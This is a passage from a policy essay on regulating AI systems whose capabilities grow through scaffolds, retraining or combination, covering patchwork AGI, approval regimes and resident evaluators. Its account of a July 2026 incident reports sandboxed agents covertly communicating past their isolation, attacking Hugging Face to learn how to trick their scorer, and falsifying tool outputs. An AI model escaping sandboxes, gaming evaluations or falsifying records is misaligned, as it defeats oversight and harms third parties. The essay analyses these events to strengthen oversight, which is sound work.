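The missing property can also appear when several products work together, even if no one changes an approved product. Aguirre sees this as an opportunity to build modular systems that combine AI components with ordinary software. No component would be close to AGI. Only the whole would be both broad and highly skilled, and people would keep strict control of it. The components might work faster if they exchanged information in a form people can't read, but he would give up that efficiency to keep the system understandable.

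He also sets a demanding standard for control. People must make the important decisions, and any part that acts by itself needs a guaranteed limit on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe it, like those engineers provide in other safety-critical industries.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect similar composites but worry about ones that nobody designed. They call the possible result "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that can together do whatever people can do, although no single agent can. Their example is a financial report that none of the agents could produce alone. One agent finds company filings and market news, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results.

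They expect such networks mainly for economic reasons. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and need some way to send each task to the right one. Standard protocols for connecting agents already make this easier. The network's abilities could grow gradually, or a better coordinator could make it broad and skilled overnight without any change to the specialists.

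Keeping people involved may not prevent this. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a network might hire people for narrow tasks, such as physical work, while still setting the goals itself. They also doubt that people could check every important action, because there could be far too many and a capable system might manipulate the checkers.

Both proposals draw on Drexler's model of AI services. Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because overseers can watch messages and payments between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a single model. They accept that someone who deliberately builds a composite system can include safeguards. But Aguirre's plan depends on the builder wanting to include them, and competition rewards builders who remove the people and the delays.

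*Distributional AGI Safety* makes an argument about the future rather than reporting an experiment, and its premise about specialists is open to doubt. Most commercial agents are built on the same few general models, so connecting them adds less breadth than connecting specialists would. Connecting them can still add speed, persistence and the ability to try many approaches at once.

Approving each part doesn't amount to approving the whole, as with Alhindi's invoice agents. Aguirre's composite would have two strong properties by his own description, and whether it had the third would depend on how much the people in it actually decided. If the operator removed them, the composite would move from RT-2 to RT-3. A regulator also can't test every possible group in advance, because a hundred approved systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

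Companies may also have a legal reason to describe a composite system as separate parts. Sun and colleagues discuss Clearview AI, which trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected that the system violated people's privacy, the company replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because privacy laws differ. A capability law could avoid this dispute by making whoever connects the parts responsible for classifying the combined system.

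### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack showed

The best evidence on what groups of agents can do comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and supposedly unable to contact the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, through a shared internal service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 later took part in the attack.

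Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. In some experiments, an agent risked failing its own task so the others could learn from the result. One agent became a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

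The incident is strong evidence against accepting a developer's word that its agents are isolated. OpenAI controlled the computers, the models and the test, and had meant to keep the agents apart. The incident also suggests that testing one agent alone can underestimate what many copies could do together.

The hacking campaign does not show that general ability can emerge from narrow or weak parts. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, reports that an internal OpenAI model carried out most of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 percent. Agents that can carry out a hacking campaign over several days are already autonomous and skilled, and these agents ran on general-purpose models. Each would probably belong in Aguirre's strictest tier on its own, so a combination rule would not have overlooked them.

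It is also uncertain how much the cooperation helped. By 13 July, when METR's study period ended, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted from them, and that it would need more experiments to judge how difficult the milestones were. To test the patchwork hypothesis directly, researchers would connect agents that each lack a property and measure whether the group has it.

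### Four ways to check

Regulators have several ways to check for a missing property, and each works better against some changes than others.

| Check | New scaffold or permissions | Further training | Several systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with the best available tools | Finds what current scaffolds can add | Works only if testers also retrain the model | Covers only the groups that testers try |
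| Limits enforced by the hosting company | Can block tools and long sessions on its own service | Can refuse to retrain the model | Can't see agents that run elsewhere |
| Renewed approval after changes | Works if the law counts changes to the system | Works if the company reports the training | Fails if no single product changes |
| Resident evaluators | See the company's own scaffolds, but not its customers' | See training as it happens | See only groups inside the company |

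Before approving a system as passive, testers would try to turn it into an agent using the strongest scaffolds they could find. Before approving it as unskilled, they would try retraining it. Others might succeed where these testers failed, so approval should also have an expiry date. For example, suppose the legal limit on autonomy is a time horizon of eight hours and a model reaches two hours with the best current scaffold. If better scaffolds double the horizon of an unchanged model every nine months, it will reach the limit in 18 months, so the approval should end before then. Nobody has a reliable figure for that rate, so a regulator would have to estimate it by retesting old models with new scaffolds.

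A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep enforcing limits after the sale. It can cap session length, refuse to connect certain tools, and limit how many copies a customer runs. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar controls for whole markets of agents. Each agent's identity would be linked to a legal owner, and its registered role would determine which tools and data it can use. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that grew suspiciously fast.

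These controls make the product less useful. An agent is valuable only if it can affect something outside its sandbox, and every channel for doing so is also a possible way out. A customer can also split a job between two hosting companies so that neither sees all of it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of these can ensure safety alone.

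The host's records need protection too. METR found that agents had falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident. All the examples it found were small tests, and the falsified outputs seemed intended to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Such transcripts could still mislead an inspector checking that an agent had stayed within its limits. Hosts should therefore record an agent's actions on a separate system that the agent can't reach.

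If developers must renew approval after changing a model, the difficulty is deciding which changes matter. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. Their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If Davidson and colleagues are right that fine-tuning usually uses less than one percent, most of it would fall far below this threshold, including some that makes a model much more capable. A trigger based on measured results would catch more of these changes. A developer could rerun a short set of tests after each change and apply for renewed approval if any score rose by more than a fixed amount.

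AI companies update their products too often for a full review of every change to be practical. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan for future changes along with the original application. They can then make those changes without a new application, as long as they follow the agreed tests. Similarly, an AI developer could get advance permission for certain tools and a maximum session length, and would need new approval to exceed those limits. Approvals should expire even if the product stays the same, because other people's scaffolds and coordinators will change. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend recertifying agents periodically as tests improve.

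The INF Treaty offers a precedent for stationing resident evaluators at AI companies. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Occasional visits to Votkinsk would not have been enough, because the factory made a legal missile with a stage that looked much like one from a banned missile. The inspections ended in 2001, but they would not have revealed the 9M729 anyway, because another organisation developed it. Resident evaluators at an AI company would likewise see what the company builds but not what its customers assemble.

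METR's investigation gives some idea of what evaluators need. Two of its staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI but ended up spending six days there over three visits. After each of their first two drafts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data, and they substantially expanded and revised their findings. Evaluators who worked there permanently could have asked for the missing data straight away.

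OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the company's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The team could not run the internal model that had done most of the work. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. It acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing decisions took account of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this. They would also need the right to choose their own questions, run any model the company has and report to the regulator without the company's approval.

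### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights defeats most of these checks. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without a hosting company, so nobody can enforce a session limit or keep a reliable record. The people who modify the model may be anonymous or live abroad, and they have little reason to apply for renewed approval. Resident evaluators can watch the developer until release, but they can't monitor the copies afterward, and nobody can recall them.

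A cloud company that rents out chips could still enforce some limits on large open models, because few people own enough hardware to run many copies. This enforcement gets less effective as models that fit on a single computer improve.

Regulators therefore have to rely almost entirely on testing open models before release. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing them for the worst possible misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm. Aguirre would not exempt open models from safety requirements, and would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. He applies part of this to closed models too, because he expects them to spread unless there is very high assurance that their developers can keep them secure. A stolen copy would be as hard to control as a published one.

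A combination rule could apply SALT II's default. If a broad and skilled model's weights are public, the law would count the model as autonomous, because somebody will supply the scaffold. The same model could stay in a lighter tier while its developer ran it as a passive service and enforced the limits. Companies that publish weights would object that this penalises openness, which lets outside researchers study models and customers adapt them. The burden would fall mainly on the most capable open models. A small model could still qualify for lighter rules if it stayed well below expert level even after testers had retrained it and given it the best scaffold, because its low skill wouldn't depend on anyone enforcing a limit.
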